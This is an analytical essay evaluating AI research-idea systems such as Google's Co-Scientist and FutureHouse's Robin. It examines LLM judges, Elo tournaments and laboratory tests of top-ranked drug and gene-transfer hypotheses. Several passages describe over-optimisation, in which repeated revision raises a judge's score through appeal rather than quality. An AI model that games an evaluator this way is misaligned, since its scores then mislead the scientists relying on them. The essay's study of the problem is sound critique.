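The experiment by Sternlicht and colleagues allows a rough check for self-preference, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the generated ideas and was also one of the judges. When it rated single ideas as novel or not, its macro-F1 was 60.7 on the human papers alone and 69.1 when its own ideas replaced the weak human papers. The two newer Claude models also improved by about eight points, while the GPT models gained between zero and four. Strong self-preference would have produced the opposite pattern. However, the generated ideas may have been easier to recognise as unoriginal, which could hide a small bias.

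The remedy for self-preference is recusal, in which a model does not judge its own ideas. Chen and colleagues use it throughout *Reconstruction*, along with reversed orders and a panel of models from four developers. Because they use these remedies together, their results can't show how much each contributed. Recusal can also bias scores. The Claude and GPT judges were more lenient towards the winning hypotheses than the Kimi and GLM judges, so an idea's score depends partly on which judge is recused.

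Using a judge from another company doesn't correct for preferences that most models share. Jiang chose a judge from a different model family than the idea generator to avoid self-preference, but the judge still rated the vaguer ideas highly.

### Mixed panels and debate

A panel of judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality and a correlation of c with every other judge's scores. The average score of k judges then has a correlation with quality of

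ρ · √k / √(1 + (k − 1) · c).

With ρ = 0.4 and four judges, this is 0.58 if c is 0.3 but only 0.45 if c is 0.7, and if the judges always agree, four are no better than one.

The evidence on combining several models as judges is mixed. In Sternlicht and colleagues' tests, the same change to a prompt helped some models and hurt others, so a panel of different models should cancel some of their errors. But all the models tested on RINoBench avoided low scores, and averaging can't correct an error that every judge makes. Panels of people face the same limit. In Wen and colleagues' study, majority votes of five experts were right less than half the time.

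Debate gives the judge more arguments to consider, and it did better than single-turn verdicts in Google's comparison, described earlier. The other studies here didn't test debate, but they give reason to doubt that more discussion would make a judge better at recognising good ideas. On RINoBench, the models made most of the arguments that reviewers had made but still drew the wrong conclusion. Extra reasoning also brought little improvement in the tests by Sternlicht and colleagues, and GPT-5.4 was about six points better at rating single ideas when it reasoned less.

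### What repeated selection does to the ideas

Selecting ideas once with a weak judge still raises their average quality, as the earlier formula for the gain from selection shows. The danger grows when a system revises the winners and selects again, because each round rewards whatever the judge scores highly, even if it doesn't make the ideas better.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an idea's quality and its appeal, where appeal is everything else that persuades the judge and is unrelated to quality. If scores correlate with quality at ρ, quality accounts for a fraction ρ² of their variance, which is 16% when ρ = 0.4. In that case, an idea that scores one point above average is, on average, 0.16 points above average in quality and 0.84 points above average in appeal.

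Quality still rises in this model, but two things can slow or reverse the rise over several rounds. Once a proposal has no obvious flaws, real improvements become harder to find, while there may always be a more impressive way to describe it. The variation in quality then shrinks, and appeal makes up more of each gain. Greater appeal can also reduce quality, for instance if the judge gives higher ratings to ambitious ideas and ambitious experiments are less likely to succeed. Past a certain point, the idea's rating would keep rising while its chance of success fell. This is called over-optimisation, and it results from treating an imperfect measure as the goal.

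Jiang's judge favoured broad frameworks that matched no later paper, and Jiang warns that optimising a system for such scores could produce ideas that sound impressive but contain little. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed an instruction not to reward trivial additions, every judge became less accurate on pairs that included a generated idea, while the effect on pairs of human papers was mostly small. This suggests that generated ideas often contain trivial additions and that judges reward them unless instructed not to. If so, revising ideas to raise their scores would add more of them.

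Human judges can push ideas in the same direction. Wen and colleagues found that mathematical complexity often misled their experts into favoring methods that performed worse. Replacing the model with a human judge would therefore change the drift but not necessarily end it.

This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments followed the same ideas through many rounds. A direct test would take ideas from each round of a tournament and measure their quality in a way the judge can't influence. Google compared Elo ratings with correct answers to exam questions, but research ideas have no known correct answers to compare against. A trained judge would need the same test, because one that is right on 77% of existing pairs could become less accurate once a generator starts writing ideas to score well with it.

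### How the pool narrows

A system that builds new ideas from earlier winners also loses variety, even if its judge picks winners at random. Suppose a system replaces 20 unrelated ideas with 20 new ones, each a revision of a randomly chosen parent. By chance, some ideas will have several descendants and others none. On average, only about 13 of the original ideas have any descendants after one round, and fewer than six do after five rounds. A judge with consistent preferences would narrow the pool faster.

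Chen and Zhang's system replaces its ideas in this way after each round. Co-Scientist keeps the original ideas, which slows the loss, but devotes most of its matches and revisions to the highest-ranked ideas.

The pool of ideas may also be narrow from the start. Ding and colleagues cite work attributing a collapse in the diversity of models' ideas to preference optimisation, which trains models towards answers that people rate highly. In the 2024 study, 95% of the ideas were duplicates even though each prompt listed the earlier titles. By the selection formula, the best of 200 distinct ideas is about three-quarters as far above average as the best of 4,000 would be, so the duplicates wasted much computation but lowered the quality of the best idea less than you might expect from their number. They matter more to a scientist who wants several different directions.

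Defenders of multi-agent systems can reply that these systems have ways to preserve diversity, such as grouping similar ideas and using models from different developers. Grouping works well with a weak judge because it barely lowers the quality of the chosen ideas. If 200 ideas fall into ten equal groups of similar average quality, the judge's scores for the ten top-scoring ideas overall would average about 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for the top-scoring idea from each group. If the judge's scores have a 0.4 correlation with true quality, choosing one idea per group lowers the average true quality of the selection by only about 0.07 standard deviations and gives the scientist ten different directions. The loss is larger if some groups are much better than others and the judge's scores reflect the difference.

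Grouping similar proposals can't add a research direction that no agent proposed, and its results depend on how the system measures similarity. Two proposals may use mostly the same words but rest on different mechanisms, or describe the same mechanism in different words.

Using models with different training could widen the pool of hypotheses. The tournament in *Reconstruction* partly protects this variety. Each of its four models writes five numbered hypotheses, and the system runs five contests, one among the four first hypotheses, one among the four second hypotheses, and so on. Each contest picks only one of the five winners. However, the hypotheses aren't numbered by topic, so two contests can still produce the same idea. If all the judges prefer the same kind of proposal, the five winners may look alike even when the models that wrote the hypotheses are varied.

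## What Google's own evaluations of Co-Scientist measured

Google tested Co-Scientist's hypotheses in several ways without laboratory experiments. It compared Elo ratings with the answers to exam questions, tracked the ratings during many runs, and entered other models and human experts into the same tournaments. Co-Scientist came first in every comparison with other systems, but a language model judged most of these comparisons, and the only one judged by people covered 11 research goals.

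### Elo ratings and correct answers

The ratings are only useful if higher-rated hypotheses tend to be better. To check this, Gottweis and colleagues used GPQA diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, so its agents proposed, reviewed and ranked many answers. They then grouped the answers to all the questions into bands of 50 Elo points. Answers in higher bands were correct more often.

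A high rating band might simply contain more answers to easy questions. To check for this, the researchers asked Gemini 2.0, the model underlying Co-Scientist, each question 32 times and used the share of correct answers to measure how difficult the question is for the model. The average share across a band's questions is the accuracy expected from Gemini 2.0 alone. If Co-Scientist's accuracy rises faster than this reference from one band to the next, the ratings contain information beyond the difficulty of the questions. The paper also ranks the answers to each question separately, so that differences in difficulty between questions can't affect the ranking. Higher-ranked answers were again more accurate on average, with both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

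Co-Scientist's top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions in GPQA diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the margin of error is about six percentage points.

A majority vote among sampled answers might have matched Co-Scientist's accuracy. Suppose Gemini 2.0 picks the right option half the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. The most common of 32 answers would then be right about 98% of the time. Voting fails mainly on questions where the model favours a wrong option. Gottweis and colleagues had 32 answers to every question but report no majority vote, so the 78.4% could come mostly from sampling many answers, with little help from reviews and debates.

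Voting can't replace a tournament for research hypotheses, because no two hypotheses are exactly alike. Tournaments could therefore be useful for research even if voting matched them on GPQA. But a judge can solve an exam question itself and prefer the entry that matches its answer, whereas it can only estimate which of two hypotheses about the cause of ALS is more promising.

Other results in the paper suggest that the system judges research hypotheses less well than exam answers. Gottweis and colleagues built a second benchmark from 200 recent biology preprints, in which the system had to rediscover each paper's hypothesis without access to the paper. They measured how well the system's review scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ordinary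 reviews reached 0.629 on GPQA but only 0.521 on the rediscovery benchmark. With guidance from the Meta-review agent, the figures were 0.634 and 0.597.

Even the guided reviews had a correlation of just 0.226 with hypothesis quality on the rediscovery benchmark. The earlier formula for the gain from selection implies that choosing the best-reviewed of 20 hypotheses would improve quality by about 0.42 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the gain from a perfect judge. The tournament may do better, since it compares hypotheses directly. The benchmark may also be too strict, because a sound hypothesis that differs from the published one can count as wrong.

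### Ratings over time on 203 research goals

Google's main evidence that Co-Scientist improves with more computation comes from 203 research goals entered into the system by 3 February 2025. Most were in biomedicine, with some in fields such as mathematics and physics. For each goal, Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses into ten groups by when the system generated them, from the earliest tenth to the latest. They recorded the highest Elo rating in each group and the average of the ten highest ratings, then averaged both figures over all the goals.

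Both curves rose throughout the run and showed no sign of levelling off. One hypothesis gains the points that another loses, so later hypotheses can pull ahead only if the judge tends to prefer them to earlier ones. The curves therefore show that Co-Scientist gets better at writing hypotheses that its own judge prefers.

Either better science or better presentation would produce this result. Suppose the Evolution agent takes the winner from a first group of 20 hypotheses and writes 20 new versions that change only the wording. Each rewording randomly moves the judge's score up or down, typically by half a standard deviation. The best version will score about 0.93 standard deviations higher than the original, although the science is the same. Another round of rewording would raise the top score again.

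Feedback from the Meta-review agent can add to this effect, because it lets later hypotheses answer objections that counted against earlier ones, whether those objections identified real flaws or reflected the judge's taste. Gottweis and colleagues stress that the system doesn't optimise Elo directly, and that Elo rises as a result of the system's feedback loops. But the feedback still comes from the same model's preferences, and they concede that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth.

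In the test of the Evolution agent on GPQA questions, the tournament judge favored revised answers more strongly than their accuracy would suggest. A revised answer finished top on 134 of 150 questions (89%). On those 134 questions, the best revised answer was correct 75.4% of the time (101 questions) and the best unrevised answer 70.9% (95 questions). The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so revision may have made no difference to accuracy.

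Revised answers may have won partly by explaining the same choice more fully, which would be an improvement in a research proposal. On the rediscovery benchmark, revision raised the average best quality score from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10. This result is better evidence of improvement because it concerns research hypotheses, but the scores are automatic and the confidence interval for the gain, 0.05 to 1.7 points, almost includes zero.

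A direct test for the 203 goals would be to show experts the best hypothesis from the first tenth of each run and the best from the last tenth, without saying which is which. If the experts preferred the later one about as often as the Elo ratings predict, the rise in Elo would be much stronger evidence that the hypotheses had improved.

### Fifteen goals with rival models and human answers

Google compared Co-Scientist with other methods on 15 difficult research goals, which seven biomedical researchers wrote in their own fields. All seven had doctorates and worked as postdoctoral researchers or faculty members. Each goal had a title, a description of what the researcher wanted, preferences about the biology or disease, the attributes of a good solution, and limits on experimental techniques. The researchers also supplied their own "best guess" at a solution.

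For each goal, Gottweis and colleagues entered the expert's guess and Co-Scientist's hypotheses into one tournament, along with answers from five single models: Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist's ratings rose during the run and eventually passed all the others by a statistically significant margin. But o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using much less computation and time.

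Co-Scientist had two large advantages in this contest. Its own Ranking agent judged the matches, and it had already reviewed and revised its hypotheses using the same criteria. The other models and the experts had no such feedback.

Co-Scientist could also enter many hypotheses, so its highest rating benefits from selection even if revision adds nothing. Because o3-mini-high came close without this advantage, best-of-N sampling with that model could plausibly have matched or beaten Co-Scientist.

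The paper describes Co-Scientist's hypotheses as higher in quality than those of the human experts, but Gemini was the only judge of that comparison. The experts' "best guesses" may also have been much shorter and less polished than proposals that the system had revised many times, and the evidence on judges in the previous section suggests that detail helps a proposal win.

Gottweis and colleagues also had Co-Scientist improve the experts' guesses. The Elo ratings of the revised guesses at first rose about as quickly as those of the system's own hypotheses, then overtook them. If Elo does measure quality, the experts' guesses were better starting points than the system's own ideas, even though the unrevised guesses lost to Co-Scientist. In that case, scientists should enter an idea of their own before starting a run. Gottweis and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

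The models that Co-Scientist was compared with are now old. Gottweis and colleagues submitted the paper in March 2025, and *Nature* accepted it in May 2026. They name Gemini 3, GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 as newer models that could run Co-Scientist and predict that these would improve its hypotheses. The newer models would also be much stronger than the old ones when used alone, and the paper doesn't test whether Co-Scientist's lead would grow or shrink.

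### Expert rankings on 11 goals

Researchers judged the results for 11 of the goals they had written. For each goal, they compared Co-Scientist's output with that of Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental and o1, without knowing which system had produced each output. They ranked the four outputs from 1 (best) to 4 and rated each from 1 to 5 for novelty and impact. A high novelty score required a hypothesis unlike anything the researcher knew to be published, and a high impact score required one that addressed an important open question and promised a substantial advance.

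Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and the highest ratings for novelty (3.64) and impact (3.09). The paper gives these averages in the text only for Co-Scientist and shows the other systems' scores in a bar chart.

An average rank of 2.36 is barely better than chance. If an expert ranks four systems at random, each system's average rank is 2.5. The variance of a single rank is

((1 − 2.5)² + (2 − 2.5)² + (3 − 2.5)² + (4 − 2.5)²) / 4 = 1.25,

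which gives a standard deviation of about 1.12. Over 11 goals, the standard error of the average is 1.12/√11, or about 0.34. Co-Scientist's average is 0.14 below 2.5, less than half a standard error. A system ranked at random would do at least this well about 39% of the time.

The comparison looks even weaker if the experts used each rank exactly once per goal. Co-Scientist's ranks over the 11 goals then add up to 26 and those of the other three systems to 84, so the three average about 2.55. The closest of them was at most two rank places behind Co-Scientist in total. If all four systems were equally good, the one that finished first by luck would have an expected average rank of about 2.1, which is better than Co-Scientist's 2.36.

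These results don't rule out that Co-Scientist is better than the other models. With 11 goals, its average rank would have had to be about 1.8 to differ significantly from chance, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. Detecting a true average rank of 2.36 with 80% power would take more than 500 goals. The ratings may also contain information that the ranks lose, because ranks don't show how far apart two ratings are, such as a 5 and a 2. However, the average impact rating of 3.09 is close to the middle of the scale. Seven experts wrote all 15 goals, so some ratings probably come from the same person and aren't fully independent.

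The chart's error bars could make the differences look more certain than they are. They show probable errors, which cover the central half of a normal distribution and are about two-thirds as long as standard errors. Bars showing 95% confidence intervals would be almost three times as long as the ones in the chart.

Gottweis and colleagues note that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings, which would support using Elo to measure quality. But with four systems, the same one would come first on both measures a quarter of the time by chance. The experts also didn't see answers from o3-mini-high or DeepSeek R1, the two rivals that had done well with much less computation. The human evaluation therefore leaves out the comparison that would best test whether Co-Scientist's extra computation is worthwhile.

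### Other judges

Four language models also ranked the same four systems on all 15 goals. The judges were o3-mini, o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental and a later version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental. Each ranked Co-Scientist's output highest on average.

Two of the four judges were OpenAI models, and both ranked Co-Scientist above OpenAI's own o1. This makes it less likely that Co-Scientist won its own tournaments only because Gemini favours text by Gemini. But all four judges may prefer long, detailed proposals. Gottweis and colleagues say that these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

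Nine haematologists and oncologists at a single institution reviewed a larger group of 78 proposals that Co-Scientist had written for using existing drugs against cancer, each in the format of a Specific Aims page. Two groups of doctors judged them on 15 questions about significance, innovation, rigour and feasibility, adapted from US National Institutes of Health grant criteria. Both groups mostly agreed or strongly agreed that the proposals met the criteria, and the two groups' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.745.

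These ratings show that specialists found the proposals credible, and the agreement between the groups suggests that the ratings weren't arbitrary. But an oncologist had already removed implausible proposals and those with little chance of reaching patients. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the scores. The doctors also weren't given proposals from a single prompt or from human researchers for comparison. Gemini's proposals might have been rated just as highly if they had been written without a tournament.

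### The August 2026 extension

In August 2026, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* extended Co-Scientist to running experiments and writing papers. In a double-blind study much larger than the human evaluation with 11 goals, 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of papers the system had produced from start to finish. The reviews showed that the system's reliability modules reduced hallucination and plagiarism and made the research safer.

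This study concerns the reliability and safety of finished papers, not idea generation. A paper can be honest and original in its wording while pursuing an unpromising idea. The reviews don't compare hypotheses from the tournament with those from a single prompt, or high-ranked hypotheses with low-ranked ones.

The extension's other results are closer to the question because they measure what happened when someone acted on the system's output. In computer science, Co-Scientist designed a method that uses extra computation when answering and outperformed six frontier models on two versions of HealthBench, a test of medical answers. In biology, it predicted from sparse images how engineered *E. coli* would spread at different concentrations of a chemical, and its predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements. These results are evidence that the extended system can produce a working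 method and an accurate prediction. However, neither result separates the choice of idea from how well the system developed it, and neither includes a comparison with an idea from a single prompt.

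## Laboratory tests of highly ranked hypotheses

Researchers have tested Co-Scientist's hypotheses about leukaemia, liver fibrosis and the spread of genes between bacteria, and at least one hypothesis held up in each case. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, tested ideas about an eye disease from its own system, Robin. How strongly these results support the rankings depends on how people chose from the ranked lists and what else they tested for comparison.

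### Leukaemia: from 30 candidates to five drugs

The leukaemia work began with 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), Gottweis and colleagues gave the 30 top-ranked candidates to expert oncologists. The oncologists favoured drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse and resistance to treatment, such as inflammation and altered metabolism. They chose five: binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. Reviewing the system's output and selecting candidates took an expert about three hours.

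The laboratory then exposed cultured leukaemia cells to each drug at a range of concentrations. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the cells' viability, and the other two did not. Binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, gave the most striking result. Its IC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum effect, was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, but much higher in a line of non-leukaemia cells.

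Binimetinib was already a known candidate for treating AML. An earlier phase II trial had tested the drug alone in patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment, and it had limited efficacy despite its strong activity in cell culture. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, and it might still work for them.

In a second round, Co-Scientist no longer received expert feedback or scores from DepMap, a database of the genes that cancer cells depend on. Experts picked KIRA6, nanvuranlat and leflunomide from the top of its ranked list. These are the three drugs from the first section that had no earlier preclinical evidence, and only KIRA6 was clearly active.

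Over both rounds, four of the eight drugs inhibited leukaemia cells. According to a figure caption in the *Nature* paper, however, laboratory experiments verified all the hypotheses Co-Scientist generated.

### How selective KIRA6 is

KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with a build-up of misfolded proteins. Co-Scientist's own review noted that researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML, though not with KIRA6, and rated the idea's novelty as moderate. KIRA6 is a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the established safety record that makes drug repurposing attractive.

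A useful cancer drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that healthy cells can tolerate. TK6, a line of non-leukaemia blood cells, serves as the comparison here.

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with TK6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times more sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times more sensitive |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | 4.8 times less sensitive |
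| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | 9.7 times less sensitive |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | n/a |

KIRA6 is therefore selective for one leukaemia line out of four. In the simplest dose-response model, a concentration d produces a fraction d/(d + IC50) of the maximum inhibition. A dose of 90 nM would then inhibit KG-1a cells by 90% and the control cells by 33%, a difference that might be large enough for a treatment. Inhibiting MOLM-13 cells by only 50% would take 1,750 nM, which would inhibit the control cells by 91%.

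Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. That hypothesis is reasonable to test next, but it was formed after seeing the results from four cell lines, to explain the best one. TK6 is also only one control line, and a patient's bone marrow contains many kinds of healthy cell.

The drugs that failed may have done better in a different cell line. The results for nanvuranlat and leflunomide come from MOLM-13, the line in which KIRA6 did worst. KIRA6 would also have looked unpromising if the laboratory had tested it only in that line.

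### Seven drug combinations

Co-Scientist also proposed combinations of drugs that might do more together than separately. There are too many possible combinations for any laboratory to test them all, which makes a good ranking especially valuable. Gottweis and colleagues tested seven combinations in two of the leukaemia lines. In MOLM-13, most of the responses were synergistic, including those to JNJ-64619178 with selinexor and to JQ1 with olaparib and MSA2. In KG-1a, which carries a mutation in the tumour-suppressor gene *TP53*, the responses were a mix of synergy and antagonism.

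For the pair, the measure was the combination index:

CI = a/A + b/B

Here a and b are the doses of the two drugs in the combination, and A and B are the doses that would have the same effect if each drug were used alone. If a is a quarter of A and b is a quarter of B, the index is 0.5. Values below 1 mean synergy and values above 1 mean antagonism.

The paper compares the observed effect of the three-drug combination with the effect of the best single drug and with the prediction of Bliss independence, which assumes that the drugs act independently. For two drugs that inhibit growth by 40% and 50%, Bliss independence predicts 70% inhibition (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). A combination that inhibits growth by 60% would beat the best single drug but fall short of the Bliss prediction, so whether it counts as synergy depends on the standard.

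The mixed results in KG-1a suggest that the success of the proposed combinations depended on the type of AML. Gottweis and colleagues conclude that Co-Scientist could find good combinations without large-scale screening. To support that conclusion, they would need to know how often other plausible combinations of the same kinds of drug are synergistic in MOLM-13. If most are, proposing seven synergistic combinations required little skill. The tests were also on leukaemia cells, and the same combinations may be synergistic against healthy cells too.

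### Liver fibrosis: the system's targets against a scientist's

The liver study is the only one of Google's drug tests with a human competitor. Fibrosis is the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role in fibrosis of epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering gene sequence. Gary Peltz, the Stanford professor who led the work with Yuan Guan, told Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the paper's data came from one carefully prepared prompt. The prompt specified both the epigenomic focus and the laboratory method.

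The system proposed three targets: histone deacetylases (HDACs), which help pack DNA tightly; DNMT1, which maintains chemical marks on DNA; and BRD4, which helps switch genes on. For comparison, Peltz reviewed the literature and selected two others, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. He had good reasons for both; EZH2 inhibitors, for instance, had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models.

Accounts differ on how the three targets were selected. Guan and colleagues present them as the system's answer. The *Nature* paper adds that experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, and *AI co-scientist*, a DeepLearning.AI news summary, reports that they chose from 15. If so, the result reflects the experts' judgment as well as the tournament ranking.

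The laboratory tested all five targets in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. Guan and colleagues had engineered the cells so that those producing collagen, the main material of scar tissue, glowed under the microscope. They added TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers fibrosis, together with a drug that inhibits one of the targets. They measured the glow to track fibrosis and counted cell nuclei to detect toxicity.

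| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No reduction in fibrosis, and toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No reduction in fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No reduction in fibrosis |

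Two of the system's three targets worked and neither of the scientist's two did. Google DeepMind (2026) presents this as a win for the system, but the difference could be due to chance. If the system and the scientist were equally good and two of the five targets were going to work, both would be among the system's three 30% of the time. Counting the seven drugs instead gives 14%, but the three BRD4 inhibitors act on the same protein, so they are not three separate successes.

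The human side of the comparison was also weak. One person, an author of the study, made both choices. The paper calls them two "other" targets. If he chose them after seeing the system's list, he could not pick HDACs or BRD4, even if he would have ranked them first. In a better test, several liver specialists would write their own ranked lists before seeing the system's.

Vorinostat is the most interesting success because the US Food and Drug Administration has already approved it as a cancer drug. Guan and colleagues write that no one had previously considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite studies in which it suppressed scar-forming cells in culture and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Peltz told Dolan that he had found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Seven of them mentioned vorinostat, and only two had tested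 it directly. The system picked out a neglected idea with some evidence behind it, which took retrieval and judgment more than invention. Such a suggestion is useful to a scientist, and this one surprised Peltz, who was writing a grant application on the subject.

The 91% reduction that Google DeepMind quotes for vorinostat refers to changes in chromatin, the packaging around DNA, not to scarring. TGFβ altered the chromatin near 636 genes, and vorinostat cut that number by 91%. A BRD4 inhibitor cut it by only 43% but still blocked fibrosis. An older type of drug that blocks the TGFβ receptor prevented all of the chromatin changes.

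The researchers added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent fibrosis. Patients usually have scarring already, and Peltz's group is now studying whether vorinostat can reduce it. The organoids also lack immune cells, which play a large part in liver disease.

### Gene transfer: a question with a hidden answer

The bacterial study tested whether the system could reach an answer that a laboratory had already found but not published. It concerned cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), stretches of DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They spread with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage particle has a capsid, which holds the DNA, and usually a tail, which injects the DNA into a cell. A cf-PICI can make its own capsid but not a tail.

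Most phages infect only one species or strain, yet identical cf-PICIs occur in several species. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London found that the tailless cf-PICI capsids leave the cell and attach to tails from phages that infect other species, so the DNA can enter new hosts.

The researchers gave Co-Scientist minimal background, all of it public, and asked how cf-PICIs could spread across species. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the system returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the top one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether the system had accessed his computer, and Google said it had not. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the team had withheld its results because of a pending patent, and infers that Co-Scientist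 could not have known of them.

Unlike in the drug studies, no one selected hypotheses from this ranking before it was compared with the result. The correct answer came first out of five, which would happen 20% of the time if the order were random. But human judgment did shape the question, because the Imperial team chose a problem it knew had an answer and described it in terms it knew were relevant.

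### How much earlier papers gave away

The result itself was unpublished, but much of the reasoning behind it was already in print. In 2017, *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* reported nearly identical islands of a related kind in two species of *Staphylococcus*. It proposed that such islands probably move between species all the time by "pirating" mechanisms that many phages share. In 2023, Penadés's group reported, in the title of a paper, that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread.

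The remaining inference was short. If a particle has a capsid but no tail, takes its tails from phages, and appears in many species, it may well take tails from the phages of many species. The papers already described particles taking tails from phages, so a system that had read them only had to drop the assumption that the tails came from a phage in the same cell.

Penadés replied in comments to *New Scientist* in 2025 that the pieces had all been published, but separately, and that the system put them together. This defence has some force, because his own team knew these papers better than anyone and still needed years. Dolan attributes this to assumptions that the system did not share. But the team also spent part of that time on experiments showing that the tails do come from other phages, whereas Co-Scientist only proposed that they could.

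*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked Co-Scientist against other language models given the same challenge. Dolan reports that none of the leading models produced the correct hypothesis. This comparison is the closest the laboratory studies come to a single-prompt control. The result counts in favour of the system, because a plain model should also have found the answer if it had been obvious from the question.

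The comparison still rests on one question, and the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a plain model gives the right answer 20% of the time. Three such models, each asked once, would all miss it 51% of the time. A single model asked 20 times would produce it at least once 99% of the time, and the remaining problem would be to recognise it. Co-Scientist generated and compared many hypotheses before returning five, so a fairer baseline would be best-of-N sampling from a plain model given the same papers.

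The other four hypotheses also had some value. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues assessed all five and found that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. This suggests that the system can generate useful ideas. It also means that being correct and being worth pursuing are different standards, and a test with one hidden answer measures only correctness.

### Robin and ripasudil

Unlike Co-Scientist in these studies, Robin also analyses experimental data and uses the results to propose the next experiment. *Robin* (2025), the preprint that introduced the system, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a common cause of sight loss in older people.

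Robin uses pairwise judgments first to rank possible assays, which are laboratory tests of whether a treatment is working, and then to rank drugs to try in the chosen assay. The choice of assay matters more because it determines what counts as success for every drug. Robin chose an assay that measures phagocytosis in retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells, which form a layer at the back of the eye. Through phagocytosis, these cells engulf and digest worn-out parts of the light-sensing cells, which keeps the retina healthy. If weak phagocytosis turns out not to drive dry AMD, the best drug in this assay could still do nothing for patients, however well Robin ranked the drugs.

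Robin proposed drugs that inhibit an enzyme called ROCK. Over repeated cycles of proposal, experiment and analysis, it identified ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use for glaucoma, as the most potent enhancer of phagocytosis among the compounds tested. Because Robin used measured results to make later proposals, its success can't be credited to the ranking of written ideas alone. A system with a mediocre judge could also find a good drug if experimental results corrected its mistakes.

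As with vorinostat, the novelty of the idea is open to dispute. *Robin* acknowledges that other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD, the form of the disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. It claims only that Robin was the first to propose them for dry AMD because of their effect on phagocytosis. Yet Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already screened for drugs that increase phagocytosis in RPE cells. The same year, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* tested ripasudil itself on RPE cells, partly because of its possible relevance to AMD. Robin connected a drug, a cell type and a desired effect that were already in the literature.

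Robin also depended on people, because Finch, the agent that analyses its data, needs prompts written by domain experts to give reliable results.

### Which comparisons are missing

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of the hypotheses from both systems as straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Such claims are less impressive than a new theory, but they are well suited to controlled tests, because a laboratory can put any other drug through the same assay. Few of the studies did so. These are the comparison groups reported for Co-Scientist:

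| Test | Low-ranked hypotheses | Random choices | Single-prompt list | Expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML, single drugs | None | None | None | None |
| AML, combinations | None | None | None | None |
| Liver fibrosis | None | None | None | Two targets from one author |
| Gene transfer | Ranks two to five, assessed by the team | None | Other language models, which missed the answer | The team's own unpublished finding |

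For Robin, comparing ripasudil with the other compounds tested shows which worked best, but not whether a plain prompt or a specialist would also have suggested ripasudil.

Without such groups, a hit rate can't show that the ranking helped, because that depends on how many plausible candidates would succeed anyway. Three of the first five leukaemia drugs succeeded. If half of all plausible candidates inhibit leukaemia cells at the concentrations used, five drugs chosen at random would produce three or more successes 50% of the time. If only a fifth do, this would happen about 6% of the time. The result would be worthless as evidence for the ranking in the first case and fairly strong in the second, and nobody measured which case applies. The hit rate itself is also very uncertain, since three out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

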